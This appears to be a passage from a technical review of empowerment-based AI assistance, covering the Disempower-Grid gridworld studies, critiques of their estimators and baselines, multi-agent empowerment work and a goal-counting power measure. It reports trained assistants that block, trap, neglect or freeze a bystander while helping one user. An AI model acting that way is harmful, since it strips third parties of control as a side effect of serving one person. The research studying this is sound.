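The experiments on training assistants to empower a person included no one else, though other people are present in many places where an assistant might be useful. A robot that cares for a person at home, for example, also works around relatives and paid carers. In a one-page conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) warned that maximising one person's empowerment in such a home might reduce another's.

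The same researchers described the full experiments that November in *When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025). They trained assistants in a hand-built gridworld with a second person in it. A revised paper co-authored with Zhang, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a theorem, a much wider range of layouts and an assistant that pursues the user's inferred goal.

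### Three agents and some boxes

Disempower-Grid is an open-source set of gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward of 1 for reaching their own goal. Their goals may be the same or different, but neither person's reward depends on the other's, so the rules don't make them rivals. Only the two people can see the goals. All three agents move at the same time.

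Boxes hem in the user at the start, and the assistant can move them. Yang and colleagues gave it four levels of ability:

- It walks around the grid and can push a box that is next to it.
- It walks around and can both push and pull.
- It has no body and can move any box on the grid to a neighbouring open cell.
- It has no body, can move any box, and can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

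An assistant that can only push may cause permanent changes, since it can't retrieve a box from a corner. A walking assistant also takes up a cell, so it can obstruct people just by standing there. Bodiless assistants can't block people this way, and they can move a box without first travelling to it.

The researchers first train the user and the bystander together by reinforcement learning while the assistant acts at random. They then fix the user's and bystander's policies and train the assistant. The random assistant exposes both to many situations without getting them used to a particularly helpful or unhelpful partner. But the bystander never learns to cope with the trained assistant, whereas a real person who found a box across the corridor every morning would start going another way or complain.

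### A push that nobody needed

In the November paper's main example, a box traps the user, and the assistant pushes it to the right, where it blocks the hallway the bystander needs to leave. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside without pushing the box. This assistant could also pull the box, so it could have reopened the hallway later, but it never did. It didn't know where the bystander was going, and its reward didn't depend on the bystander's control.

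Yang and colleagues trained the assistant with four different objectives, all based on the user's empowerment or choice, and the bystander lost control under every one. They got the same result in an example grid for each of the other three abilities. The bystander's reward could also fall along with its empowerment. This is important evidence because whether an agent reaches a goal doesn't depend on how anyone estimates empowerment.

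Limiting the assistant's ability did not protect the bystander. The assistant that could only push gave the user less control than the one that could also pull, but it took about as much control from the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that restricting an assistant may prevent side effects only by making it less helpful, but in this grid the restriction made the assistant less helpful and prevented almost none of the bystander's loss of control.

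The Disempower-Grid experiments also included 110 variations of the hallway grid, with the keys and goals moved but the walls, boxes and starting positions unchanged. An assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and stopped the assistant from pushing the box there. Whether the user and the bystander wanted the same thing made little difference. The bystander's loss of empowerment came from the layout, especially a passage that only one agent could use at a time.

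The 110 variations are one map with different goals, so they provide little evidence of how common the problem is elsewhere. Yang and colleagues also used a loose rule, labelling a layout as disempowering if the user's average empowerment rose between the first five rounds of training and the last five while the bystander's fell by any amount. Under that rule, a layout where the assistant reliably helped the user and had no effect on the bystander would get the label about half the time by chance.

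Chance can't explain why 106 of 110 layouts got the label. The researchers also tested a remedy, which was to train an assistant to raise both people's empowerment. That assistant still got the label in 55 layouts, but chance might explain some of these, because the bystander's empowerment there was on average only 0.59% lower than with a random assistant, and the difference was not statistically significant.

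### Defining the loss

The revised paper defines disempowerment as the bystander's effective empowerment with a reference assistant that acts at random, minus its effective empowerment with the trained assistant, both averaged over whole episodes. This averaging can make a brief total loss of control equal to a long partial one. For a bystander with 1.5 bits of effective empowerment, losing all of it for a fifth of an episode and losing a fifth of it throughout both count as 0.3 bits of disempowerment. The brief loss could matter far more if it came just as the bystander was about to reach its goal.

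### The theorem on trade-off actions

The theorem concerns trade-off actions, which raise the user's empowerment and lower the bystander's. Roughly, if a trained assistant systematically chooses these actions and the rest of its behaviour restores only a limited amount of the bystander's control, the bystander ends up disempowered.

A simplified version shows how the argument works. Suppose that in a fraction p of all steps, the assistant's trade-off actions leave the bystander with at least δ bits less than it would have had with the reference assistant. In the remaining steps, the bystander is better off than with the reference assistant by at most ε bits. Then:

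Disempowerment ≥ p × δ − (1 − p) × ε

If p is 0.3 and δ is 0.6 bits, the trade-off actions take at least 0.18 bits from the bystander on average. If the assistant never helps the bystander in the other steps, ε is zero and the guaranteed loss is 0.18 bits. If it gives back up to 0.1 bits in each of those steps, the guaranteed loss falls to 0.11 bits. If it could give back up to 0.3 bits in each, the right-hand side would be −0.03, and the bystander might gain overall.

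The conclusion therefore follows mostly from the bounded-offset assumption, which limits ε. To assume that the gains can't make up for the losses is already to assume a net loss, and the only step left is subtraction. The user's empowerment doesn't appear in the inequality. It explains why an assistant might choose trade-off actions, but the theorem assumes that the assistant chooses them often enough to matter.

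The theorem is more useful for deciding what to measure than for predicting disempowerment. Checking whether the offset is small enough in a new building requires measuring the bystander's control there with each assistant, and those two measurements already give the disempowerment.

The hallway also shows that an assistant can reduce a bystander's control even when helping the user doesn't require it. Pushing the box raised the user's control and lowered the bystander's, so it fits the definition of a trade-off action, but stepping aside would have helped the user equally without reducing anyone's control. An assistant trained only on the user's control has no reason to prefer the harmless action when both score the same, and which one it learns may depend on what it happened to try early in training.

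### How often it happens

For the revised paper, Yang and colleagues tested 100 randomly generated layouts in each condition. They compared an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment with one that infers the user's goal and helps them reach it. The table shows the share of layouts in which the bystander was disempowered.

| Assistant's ability | Maximises user's empowerment | Pursues user's inferred goal |
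|---|---|---|
| Walks and moves neighbouring boxes (two versions, with and without pulling) | 43% and 56% | 49% and 61% |
| Moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Moves any box and can freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

With 100 layouts, a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The differences of five or six points between the two objectives for the walking assistants could therefore easily be due to chance, but the differences of 27 and 69 points for the bodiless assistants are far too large for that.

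These results change the meaning of the November findings. Yang and colleagues had presented disempowerment as a danger of objectives that ignore people's goals, which many researchers had hoped would be safer than guessing the goals and getting them wrong. But the assistant that pursued an inferred goal disempowered the bystander at least as much, and much more when it had the more powerful abilities. Both assistants serve one person and give no weight to the other. The change of title, from empowerment that disempowers to assisting one person at another's expense, fits this broader finding.

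Giving the assistant more abilities had opposite effects under the two objectives. The empowerment-maximising assistant disempowered the bystander less often when it had no body, probably in part because it could no longer physically block anyone. Another likely reason is that a walking assistant has to push a box away from itself, so where the box goes depends on which side the assistant can reach, whereas a bodiless assistant can move the box to any open neighbouring cell. This gives it more ways to free the user without blocking the bystander, though its objective doesn't make it look for them.

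Yang and colleagues describe several behaviours that produce the rates. In blocking, the assistant or a box it has moved closes one of the bystander's routes. In trapping, boxes close every route and the bystander's reading falls to zero. Freezing also reduces the reading to zero, but without any obstacle and only for a few steps at a time.

Neglect is different because the assistant frees the user but leaves the bystander stuck behind an existing obstacle that the assistant could have moved. As in the corridor example, this counts as a loss only in comparison with a random assistant, which would sometimes have moved the obstacle by accident.

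The table also doesn't show how much control the bystanders lost. A condition in which many bystanders lost a little would have a higher rate than one in which a few lost everything.

### Why an assistant would freeze someone

The goal-pursuing assistant's rate was 58% without the freeze action and 96% with it, the highest in the table. The empowerment-maximising assistant's rate was 31% without the freeze action and 27% with it. Although 27% is the lowest rate in the table, the difference between the two is well within the margin of error.

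Maximising a user's empowerment can lead an assistant to freeze other people. In the November paper's example grid, Yang and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for the user's empowerment, and it learned to freeze the bystander. It used the freeze more often as training went on, and the more it did so, the more control the user had and the less the bystander had.

Freezing a bystander can raise or lower the user's empowerment, depending on where the bystander is. Suppose the user can either step through a gap or stay put, and a wandering bystander gets into the gap first half the time. If the user picks each option half the time, their action gives 0.31 bits of information about where they end up. If the assistant freezes the bystander away from the gap, the step always works and the figure rises to 1 bit. If it freezes the bystander in the gap, the step never works and the figure falls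 to zero. This dependence on position may be why freezing appeared in the example grid without pushing up the rate across random layouts.

An assistant trying to get the user to a particular goal has simpler reasons to freeze a bystander. A moving bystander might get in the way, and once the path is clear of boxes, the assistant has little else to do with its turns. Freezing a bystander who is off the user's path has no downside for the assistant. This explanation fits the measured rates, but they do not prove it. An easy check would be to count how often the assistant freezes a bystander who is nowhere near the user's route.

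### A short-sighted estimate

The procedure in the revised paper's appendix varies only a person's first action and makes all other moves at random. The definition, however, covers the whole sequence of actions, with the trained assistant still acting as it learned to. The problems described below are inferred from reading that procedure and the one for generating layouts. They could distort the rates, but only new runs could show whether they do, and by how much.

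At a horizon of one step, the estimate equals the effective empowerment of a person who moves at random. At longer horizons, the random steps obscure the effect of the first action. The table shows what a bystander in a long corridor loses when a box stands right beside them and nobody moves it. The bystander again has five possible actions, and nobody else is nearby.

| Horizon | Loss of empowerment | Loss of effective empowerment for a random walker, whole sequence | Loss when only the first action counts |
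|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 0.58 bits | 0.65 bits | 0.65 bits |
| 2 steps | 0.74 bits | 0.80 bits | 0.28 bits |
| 3 steps | 0.81 bits | 0.86 bits | 0.19 bits |

As the horizon gets longer, the box has a larger effect on what the bystander can do but a smaller effect on the estimate. The estimate still falls by about half or more in each case, so it would usually show correctly that the bystander lost control, though it understates how much.

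The drop is harder to estimate when the box is farther away. If the box is three cells away, the bystander's three-step empowerment drops by 0.22 bits, but the estimate drops by only 0.004 bits, because the box makes a difference only if the bystander steps towards it and then happens to move the same way twice more.

Sampling error can easily hide a change that small. Estimates of mutual information from a limited number of simulations tend to be too high, because chance differences between the actions' outcomes look like influence. With five actions, 100 simulations of each and ten possible final cells, the excess is about 0.05 bits. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels much of the excess, but not all, because the excess is larger when more cells are within reach.

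The estimator exaggerates the effect of a temporary freeze. A frozen bystander's first action does nothing, so the estimate is zero until the freeze ends, whatever the horizon. Under the full definition, a bystander who stays frozen for four steps of a six-step horizon can still use the other two. In a corridor, they can reach five cells instead of 13, so their empowerment falls from 3.70 bits to 2.32 rather than to zero. Because the estimator also understates the effect of a distant obstacle, it is risky to compare the freezing condition with the others.

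Replacing the trained assistant with a random one inside the simulation can completely hide a loss of control. For example, a trained assistant might wait beside a doorway and step into it whenever the bystander comes near, so that the bystander can never get through. While the bystander is still a few steps away, the doorway is open, and the simulated assistant is as likely to wander off as to block it. The estimate would reflect the obstruction only when the assistant was already in the doorway, and even then the simulation might move it out again. The definition would capture the whole loss because it includes how the assistant reacts.

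The estimator also records only the person's final position. The November grids contain keys as well as goals, but being able to pick up a key does not affect the estimate unless it changes where the person can go within the horizon. An assistant that put a key out of the bystander's reach could prevent them from reaching the goal with little change in the estimate.

The losses in the hallway are still well supported, because the box was close to the bystander, the passage had no second exit, and the bystander's reward also fell. The rates in the random layouts are less certain, because they cover all kinds of obstructions, near and far, and the estimate determines whether each layout counts as disempowering.

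### Compared with what?

Like the random helper in the corridor, the random assistant in these experiments does some harm of its own, which shrinks the measured loss. It sometimes stands in a passage, pushes a box into it or, if it has the ability, freezes the bystander.

The effect could be large in the freezing condition. Suppose the reference assistant can move each of three boxes in four directions or freeze the bystander, for a total of 13 actions. If it picks an action at random in every step and each freeze lasts four steps, the bystander is frozen about 27% of the time. A bystander with 1.58 bits when free would then average 1.15 bits.

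If a trained assistant never freezes anyone but leaves a box beside the bystander for half of the episode, the bystander averages 1.29 bits. That is 0.14 bits more than with the random assistant, so the layout would not count as disempowering, even though it is 0.29 bits less than with an idle assistant. The empowerment-maximising assistant's rate of 27% may therefore be low partly because the random assistant reduces the bystander's control so much. The goal-pursuing assistant's 96% is more striking against this baseline, because that assistant had to leave the bystander with less control than one that already freezes people by accident.

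In other layouts, as in the cases of neglect, comparison with a random assistant makes the trained one look worse. Using an idle assistant as the reference would remove those cases but add others, so the published rates alone are not enough to tell whether the change would raise or lower them.

The comparison also favours the reference because the bystander learned its policy alongside a random assistant. It is well adapted to that assistant's mistakes but has no experience with the trained assistant. Some of the measured loss may come from this inexperience, and a bystander that kept learning might recover part of it.

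### Layouts built around a trapped user

The layout generator scatters walls at random, then looks for a starting cell with few open neighbours where boxes could trap the user. It chooses goals that the user could reach if the boxes weren't there and that the bystander can reach from its own starting cell. It then puts the trapping boxes next to the user, finds the bystander's shortest path, and places the remaining boxes away from that path. If the bystander can no longer reach its goal, the generator tries again.

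Every layout starts with a user who needs help and a bystander who doesn't. This is a sensible way to study the problem, because it gives the assistant something to do and the bystander something to lose. But because of this choice, the percentages don't estimate how often assistants would disempower bystanders in buildings generally. If the user could already move freely, the assistant would have less reason to rearrange the boxes, and a bystander who started out stuck might benefit from the rearrangement.

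The generator keeps the spare boxes off the bystander's path, which may lower the rates because the assistant has fewer boxes nearby to block the bystander with. The bystander might be in more danger in a cluttered storeroom than in these grids. Wall density also matters, since Yang and colleagues found that the bystander's loss of control requires a bottleneck. Random walls create many passages that only one person can use at a time, which architects usually try to avoid.

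Other researchers could test most of these doubts quickly using the public code. Yang and colleagues report that training all three agents for one objective in one layout takes 55 seconds on a single graphics card. At that speed, the 800 combinations of layout and assistant used for the table of rates would take about twelve hours. To replace the random reference with an idle one, researchers would only need to rerun the same layouts with an assistant that does nothing, without retraining the other assistants.

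## Coupled agents that each seek their own control

When two agents act at the same time, each one's control depends on the room, on what the other agent does, and on how much of the other's behavior it can predict. In their grid estimates, Yang and colleagues had every agent move at random. Other researchers have studied what changes when agents know something about one another, or when all of them try to increase their own control.

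### Two switches and a lamp

Suppose two people each have a switch that can point left or right. A lamp lights if the switches match, and the first person senses only the lamp. If the second person sets their switch by tossing a coin out of sight, the lamp lights half the time whatever the first person does. The first person's empowerment is therefore zero. The lamp can still end up on or off, so a measure based on reachability would show no loss.

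| Second person's behaviour | First person's empowerment |
|---|---|
| Tosses a coin, unseen | 0 bits |
| Chooses left three times in four, unseen | 0.19 bits |
| Chooses left nine times in ten, unseen | 0.53 bits |
| Always chooses left, unseen | 1 bit |
| Chooses first, in plain view | 1 bit |

If the second person follows a completely regular habit, the first person has as much control as if they could watch. This also means that the second person can take away all of the first person's control just by becoming unpredictable, without touching the first person's switch or the lamp.

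Ruiz-Serra and colleagues include this dependence in their definition. They calculate a human's empowerment relative to a robot's policy by averaging over the actions the robot might take in each state. The same person in the same room therefore has a different empowerment value for each policy the robot could follow.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv analysed an abstract version of the lamp in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents* (2012). They distinguished the control an agent has if it knows the other's simultaneous action from the control it has if the two agents only share some background information. By the first standard, a person at the switches always has 1 bit, even if they can only guess the other's action. They pointed out that an agent can't normally know another's simultaneous action unless both are acting on a common source of information.

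A common source, such as a clock, can still help the two people divide their control of the lamp. If both vary their choices without coordinating, the best equal split is about 0.21 bits each. If they use the clock to take turns, one can keep their choice fixed while the other varies theirs, and each averages 0.5 bits. The total never exceeds 1 bit, because the lamp has only two states.

Capdepuy and colleagues also put two agents on a line of cells. The agents can't occupy the same cell, and each senses both positions. The table shows how many bits of information their combined actions can carry into the next state.

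| Cells between the agents | Left or right only | Left, right or stay, acting independently | Left, right or stay, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2.5 | 2.58 |
| One | 2 | 2.92 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 3.17 | 3.17 |

When two empty cells separate the agents, their nine combinations of moves have nine different results. When the agents are touching, only six results are possible. Coordination then helps them avoid combinations that duplicate each other's results, but the gain here is small. In a sample of about 1.5 million simple channels, coordination never more than doubled the pair's capacity.

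The second column is more surprising, because collisions don't reduce the agents' measured control. An agent that tries to go right and gets blocked stays where it was, which is still a different result from going left. If the agents can also choose to stay, being blocked has the same result as staying, so measured control drops. The available actions therefore partly determine whether a collision counts as a loss of control, even if the agent badly wanted to go right in both cases.

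### Crowds that look for control

Five years earlier, the same researchers had simulated larger groups. In the first experiment of *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), two agents moved around an eight-by-eight grid whose opposite edges were joined. Capdepuy and colleagues varied the size of the agents' bodies and how much each could sense of the other's position. Sharing more information raised the agents' control, but only if their bodies could collide. Larger bodies also raised control, up to a certain size.

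This result depends on an unusual version of the measure, so it is not clear evidence that agents gain control by getting in each other's way. The measure here assumes that an agent doesn't know its starting cell and uses the same mix of actions wherever it starts. An agent that may start anywhere and never collides with anything may also end anywhere, whatever it does, so its reading is zero. If it knew its starting cell and had accurate sensors, its four moves would give it 2 bits. The readings in the experiment were all below 0.02 bits, so the agents would have had far more control if they had known where they were.

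The second experiment had up to about a hundred agents, all moving at random. Control peaked at an intermediate density, because packed agents couldn't move and isolated ones had nothing to sense. The sensors detected only how many other agents were nearby, so the peak depends partly on the choice of sensor. A solitary agent that could sense its own position would have had plenty of control.

In the third experiment, 1,000 agents on a larger grid sought their own control. Each sensed the number of agents in the surrounding seven-by-seven square and moved towards the count that had been associated with the most control. After every million moves, the program used the accumulated records to update the control associated with each count. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a ring of other agents, and later abandoned them for other structures. Each agent's control depended on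 how the others behaved, and their behaviour depended on the control they had measured so far. This feedback never settled permanently in the runs that Capdepuy and colleagues describe.

### Training partners to react

Agents that learn together may come to expect each other's usual moves instead of watching for the actual ones, and then fail when a partner changes. To discourage this, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication* (van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues, 2020) adds a measure of influence to the agents' shared reward.

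For pairs of agents, the researchers used transfer empowerment from one agent's action to the other's next action. For larger groups, they treated the team as a single agent and used the capacity from everyone's combined actions to the next state. They call this "joint empowerment", but it is not a sum of the agents' individual values.

They compared their method with MADDPG, a standard way of training several agents together. In the first task, a speaker that can see the target sends symbols to a listener that has to reach it. A harder version has more possible targets than symbols, and obstacles that only the speaker can see. In another task, three agents each have to reach a different landmark. In the last, three simulated cars share a road.

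| Task and outcome | With the influence term | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker and listener, easy: target reached | 91.1% | 92.0% |
| Speaker and listener, hard: target reached | 61.1% | 40.5% |
| Speaker and listener, hard: obstacles hit | 31.1% | 49.4% |
| Three landmarks: success | 95.9% | 80.5% |
| Three landmarks: collisions | 13.3% | 53.3% |
| Cars at junctions: collisions | 5.6% | 12.7% |
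| Cars among obstacles: collisions | 12.4% | 31.9% |

The landmark and driving results use the team measure, and the speaker results use transfer empowerment. A follow-up, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions*, reported weaker results for transfer empowerment. On the simplest task, the listener's average distance from the target was 0.414 with the influence term and 0.221 without it. The two methods were about equal on a task of medium difficulty, and the influence term helped only on the hardest one, where it cut the rate of obstacle hits from 0.603 to 0.266. The agents did not learn noticeably faster with it. The learning curves average only three training runs, so the smaller differences may not mean much.

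In the follow-up, the speaker also gained nearly perfect control over the listener's movements. Both papers acknowledge that the measure does not account for whether a reaction is good, the same weakness it had as a proxy for a robot's obedience.

The team measure has a different weakness. It doesn't show how control is distributed between the agents. Two agents with four options each can produce 16 outcomes between them, or 4 bits. A team in which one agent has 16 options and the other has only one also has 4 bits.

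### Other agents as interference

Shah and colleagues keep the agents' readings separate and treat the group as an interference channel, a model engineers use for radio links that share a frequency. An agent's actions are the signal, and its receiver is the part of its own future that its sensor detects. Any effect of other agents' actions on that sensor counts as extra noise.

With one action and one sensed quantity, the reading in bits is:

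Empowerment = ½ × log2(1 + signal power / (noise power + interference power))

Signal power depends on how widely the agent can vary its actions and how strongly they move the sensed quantity. If the signal power is 3 and the noise power is 1, the signal-to-noise ratio is 3 and the agent has ½ × log2(1 + 3), or 1 bit, of control. If a neighbour adds interference with a power of 2, the ratio falls to 1 and the agent has 0.5 bits. To get back to 1 bit, it would need three times its original signal power.

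Most agents can influence more than one thing, so they have to divide a limited power budget. The best way to divide it is called water-filling. The agent puts power first where the noise is lowest, as water fills the deepest part of a basin first, until the noise plus the added power is equal everywhere it has added power.

With several agents, each agent's best division of power depends on how the others divide theirs. Shah and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure for one agent after another until the divisions stop changing, a method called iterative water-filling. In an invented example, two robots each have a power of 4 to divide between north–south and east–west movement. Robot 1 has a noise level of 1 north–south and 3 east–west, and robot 2 has 3 north–south and 1 east–west. Half the power that either robot puts into a direction reaches the other as interference.

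| Step | Noise plus interference (north–south, east–west) | Division of power (north–south, east–west) |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1, ignoring robot 2 | 1, 3 | 3, 1 |
| Robot 2 responds | 4.5, 1.5 | 0.5, 3.5 |
| Robot 1 responds | 1.25, 4.75 | 3.75, 0.25 |
| Robot 2 responds | 4.875, 1.125 | 0.125, 3.875 |
| Where they settle | 1, 5 for robot 1; 5, 1 for robot 2 | 4, 0 for robot 1; 0, 4 for robot 2 |

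Each robot ends up with one direction to itself and a reading of 1.16 bits. That is slightly less than the 1.21 bits either would have alone, but more than the 0.94 bits each would have if both kept the division that was best when alone. This is a Nash equilibrium, because neither robot can raise its own reading by changing only its own division.

This equilibrium provides a score only for a state, so an agent chooses the action that leads to the highest score. Shah and colleagues call an agent egoistic if it raises its own score and altruistic if it raises the score of another specified agent.

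### Two pendulums on a tendon

The first experiment joins the tips of two pendulums with an elastic tendon. Each agent twists the hinge of its own pendulum, senses that pendulum's angle and looks 1.3 seconds ahead. An agent has the most control when its pendulum is near the top, where it is unstable and a small push greatly changes where it will be a second later. At the bottom, gravity undoes most of what the agent does.

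Shah and colleagues varied the maximum torque of each agent. When both were egoistic and one was much stronger, the stronger agent usually swung to the top and stayed there, holding the weaker one down through the tendon. When their strengths were similar, both could reach the top together, though each then generally had less control than a dominant agent. Neither reached the top with a torque below about 0.5.

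They then made the right-hand agent altruistic, so that it raised the left-hand agent's control. The left-hand pendulum reached the top over a much larger range of torques, including some at which it could not reach the top when both agents were egoistic.

The dominant agent's objective has no hostile term, unlike that of the game opponent, which puts a negative weight on the player's empowerment. It pins the other pendulum only because that is how it gets its own control, which shows that agents can restrict each other without trying to. Whether the weaker agent has been disempowered depends on the reference policy. The egoistic partner deprives it of a chance to reach the top that it would have with an altruistic partner. The comparison with a partner that does nothing is less obvious, since a weak pendulum tied to a heavy, motionless one might not get up either.

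### Flocks

The second experiment uses a flock of 125 agents that move at constant speed and tend to turn towards their neighbours' average heading, as in a standard flocking model by Vicsek and colleagues. Each agent can also steer, and senses only its own heading.

Without steering, the flock soon lined up, and average empowerment fell steadily as it did. An agent in an aligned flock can try to turn, but its neighbours pull it back. When each agent steered to increase its own control, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Shah and colleagues measure alignment with a number that is 1 if all agents face the same way and 0 if their headings cancel out. It approached 1 without steering and stayed near 0 with steering.

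In a third setup, 99 agents steered to raise the empowerment of one leader. The followers lined up with one another, and the leader moved the opposite way. The leader's control rose, and Shah and colleagues describe the rest of the flock as sacrificing its own freedom of direction. This resembles an assistant that serves one user at everyone else's expense, except that here the agents who help are also the ones who lose out.

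The leader probably takes its odd position because of the same instability that draws the pendulums to the top. An agent facing directly against its neighbours is balanced between turning left and turning right, so the flock amplifies a slight push either way. If this is the reason, the high reading reflects how much difference a small action makes, not whether the leader could choose a heading and easily keep it.

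Shah and colleagues contrast their flock with one that Charlesworth and Turner simulated in 2019, in which agents stayed together and aligned while trying to keep as many different future views open as possible. Two groups that both try to keep their options open can therefore organise themselves in opposite ways, because the choice of sensor determines what counts as an option.

### Finding out who affects whom

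The method's most useful step for detecting a loss of control probably comes before any water-filling, when Shah and colleagues calculate how much a small action by each agent would change each agent's future state. The result is a table with a separate entry for every ordered pair of agents, so the effect of A on B can differ from the effect of B on A.

In the 125-agent flock, these coupling terms were about 730 times weaker for agents between 1.76 and 3.52 units apart than for closer pairs, and almost zero beyond that. The calculation can therefore ignore most pairs, which makes it practical for large groups. An investigator could set one agent's power to zero, recalculate, and see whose readings rise.

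As with the pedestrians in a crowd, such a test would not divide a loss neatly among several agents. In the one-dimensional example, suppose two neighbours each contribute 1 to the interference of 2. Removing either one raises the agent's reading from 0.5 bits to 0.66, and removing both raises it to 1. The two separate gains add up to 0.32 bits, less than the 0.5 bits gained by removing both neighbours together.

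More seriously, the interference depends on what the neighbours could do with their power budgets, so a strong neighbour that stays still counts as much as an equally strong one that moves constantly. In any given position of the pendulums, the coupling through the tendon is also the same whether the stronger agent intends to help or to dominate. Like transfer empowerment, the coupling terms show which agents could affect which others, but not whether any agent lost control.

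The calculation also works only for small actions. Shah and colleagues build on a single-agent method from *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023). The method assumes that actions are weak and average to zero, and it approximates their effects as linear changes around the path the system would take if nobody acted. This suits a pendulum, where the task is to time weak pushes well, much better than it suits locked doors and boxes. Someone standing in the middle of a room would have the same measured control whether or not the door was locked, because no small movement from there reaches the door.

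Treating other agents as noise can also overstate how much control an agent loses, as the lamp example shows. If the neighbour in the one-dimensional example sways in a regular rhythm, an agent that knows the rhythm can allow for it and keep its full 1 bit, but the formula would still give 0.5. Radio engineers exploit this kind of regularity. *Interference Mitigation in Large Random Wireless Networks* (2011) describes a receiver that first decodes a strong interfering signal, then subtracts it and reads its own signal almost as if there had been no interference. *Fundamental Limits of Communications in Interference Networks* (2012) describes a regime of "very strong" interference that doesn't reduce capacity.

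Ignoring such structure does little harm under some conditions. Geng, Sun and Jafar (2014), in *On the Optimality of Treating Interference as Noise*, start from the condition that each link's own signal, in decibels, is at least as strong as the strongest interference it causes plus the strongest it receives. Adding decibels means multiplying power ratios, so if two agents each have a signal three times as strong as the noise and cause each other interference twice as strong as the noise, the product is 4, which is more than 3, and the guarantee does not apply. The analogy with radio is loose, but it suggests that the noise assumption is least reliable for strongly coupled agents, which are most able to take control from each other.

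Strong coupling can also prevent the calculation from reaching a unique answer. For convergence, Shah and colleagues rely on *Convergence of Iterative Water-Filling in Multi-User Non-Cooperative Power Control* (Wang, 2025), which shows that the procedure reaches a unique equilibrium if the agents interfere with each other weakly enough. With stronger interference, it may cycle or diverge. Suppose the two robots have a noise level of 1 in both directions, and each one's power reaches the other at double strength. If both divide their power equally between the directions, each has 0.49 bits. If each puts all its power into a different direction, each has 1.16 bits. In both cases, neither robot can do better by changing its own division alone. A calculation that starts from the equal division stays there, so the result for the same two robots can depend on where the calculation starts.

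Finally, the equilibrium doesn't describe how the agents move. When an agent chooses its next action, it assumes that all the others will do nothing, although it scores the resulting state as if they might use their full power. In the pendulum experiment, where each step lasts a hundredth of a second, ignoring the other agent's action probably makes little difference. But an agent that chooses this way never anticipates a response. It wouldn't hold back because its neighbour was about to push, or make room expecting its neighbour to do the same, as people do in a corridor.

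## Measures that count attainable goals instead of distinguishable outcomes

Empowerment counts the outcomes an agent can tell apart, whether or not anyone would want them. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes counting the goals a person could attain instead. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) develops the idea into a fuller theory.

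Their main objection is that a person can have a large channel capacity and still be unable to get what they want. The calculation also ignores people's limited ability to find and use their options. It has no rule for combining the control of several people, which a robot in a shared building would need.

### Counting goals

In this theory, a goal is a set of states a person might want to bring about, such as all the states in which they are outside the building. The robot needs a list of possible goals and a model of how the person would behave when pursuing each one, but it doesn't try to work out which goal the person has.

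The person's capability for a goal is the probability that they would reach it, discounted for delay. It is 1 if they have attained the goal and 0 if the episode has ended without it. Otherwise it is the average capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount factor slightly below 1. With a factor of 0.9, a goal that the person is certain to reach in two steps has a capability of 0.81, and one they have an even chance of reaching in two steps has a capability of 0.405. Heitzig and Potham list six conditions that any such measure should meet, and they choose the simplest of the several formulas that meet them.

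Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

Individual power = log2 of the sum of (capability)^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) sets how much reliability matters. The table applies the formula to a hotel lift, with ζ = 2, four floors as the possible goals, and no discount for delay.

| Lift | Capability for each floor | Individual power | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four buttons that always work | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 bits | 2 bits |
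| Two buttons that always work | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| One button for floor 1 or 2 at random, one for floor 3 or 4 at random | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Always goes to floor 2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Stops at any floor at random | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | −2 bits | 0 bits |

The lift with two certain options therefore scores 1 bit on individual power, while the lift with four options that each depend on a coin toss scores 0. The two lifts score equally on empowerment, and would also score equally on individual power if ζ were 1.

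Heitzig and Potham impose conditions that determine the general form of the formula. Delaying every goal equally should not change which of two situations ranks higher, which leads to raising the capability to a power. The scores of independent choices should add up, which leads to the logarithm. Preferring reliable options requires ζ to be above 1. They favour 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical. In the table, full control over four floors scores 2 bits, and leaving everything to chance scores −2.

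In the 2026 theory, every state must also satisfy at least one goal on the list. A goal the person has already attained then adds 1 to the sum, so individual power can't fall below zero. The table leaves out this requirement, as do some of Heitzig and Potham's own examples. Including it would give the two certain options 1.58 bits and the four coin-toss options 1 bit, which doesn't change their ranking.

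The list of goals matters much more. If the guest cares only about being in the lower or upper half of the building, the lift with two unreliable buttons works perfectly and scores 1 bit. Likewise, the lamp with 256 colours stops looking valuable only if its colours are not on the list. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that splitting some goals into many more variations than others can distort a list. One remedy they suggest is to make every possible state a goal, which removes the designer's discretion but puts all 256 colours back on the list.

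### How it relates to empowerment

Heitzig and Potham prove a connection for a single choice in which every outcome is its own goal. If ζ is 1 and the person always picks the best action for their goal, individual power is at least as large as empowerment. For higher values of ζ, it is at least as large as this quantity:

max over p(a) of [I(A; S) − (ζ − 1) × H(S | A)]

This is empowerment with a penalty for the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known. For the lift with two unreliable buttons, the mutual information and the remaining uncertainty are both 1 bit, so the result is zero when ζ is 2. They conjecture that similar inequalities hold for sequences of choices.

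Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive the relation starting from goals, and their proof covers sequences. If a person can reliably attain any of several goals, an observer can tell from what happens which goal the person was pursuing. That information can only have passed through the person's actions, so the person's empowerment must be at least as large as the amount of information the observer gains.

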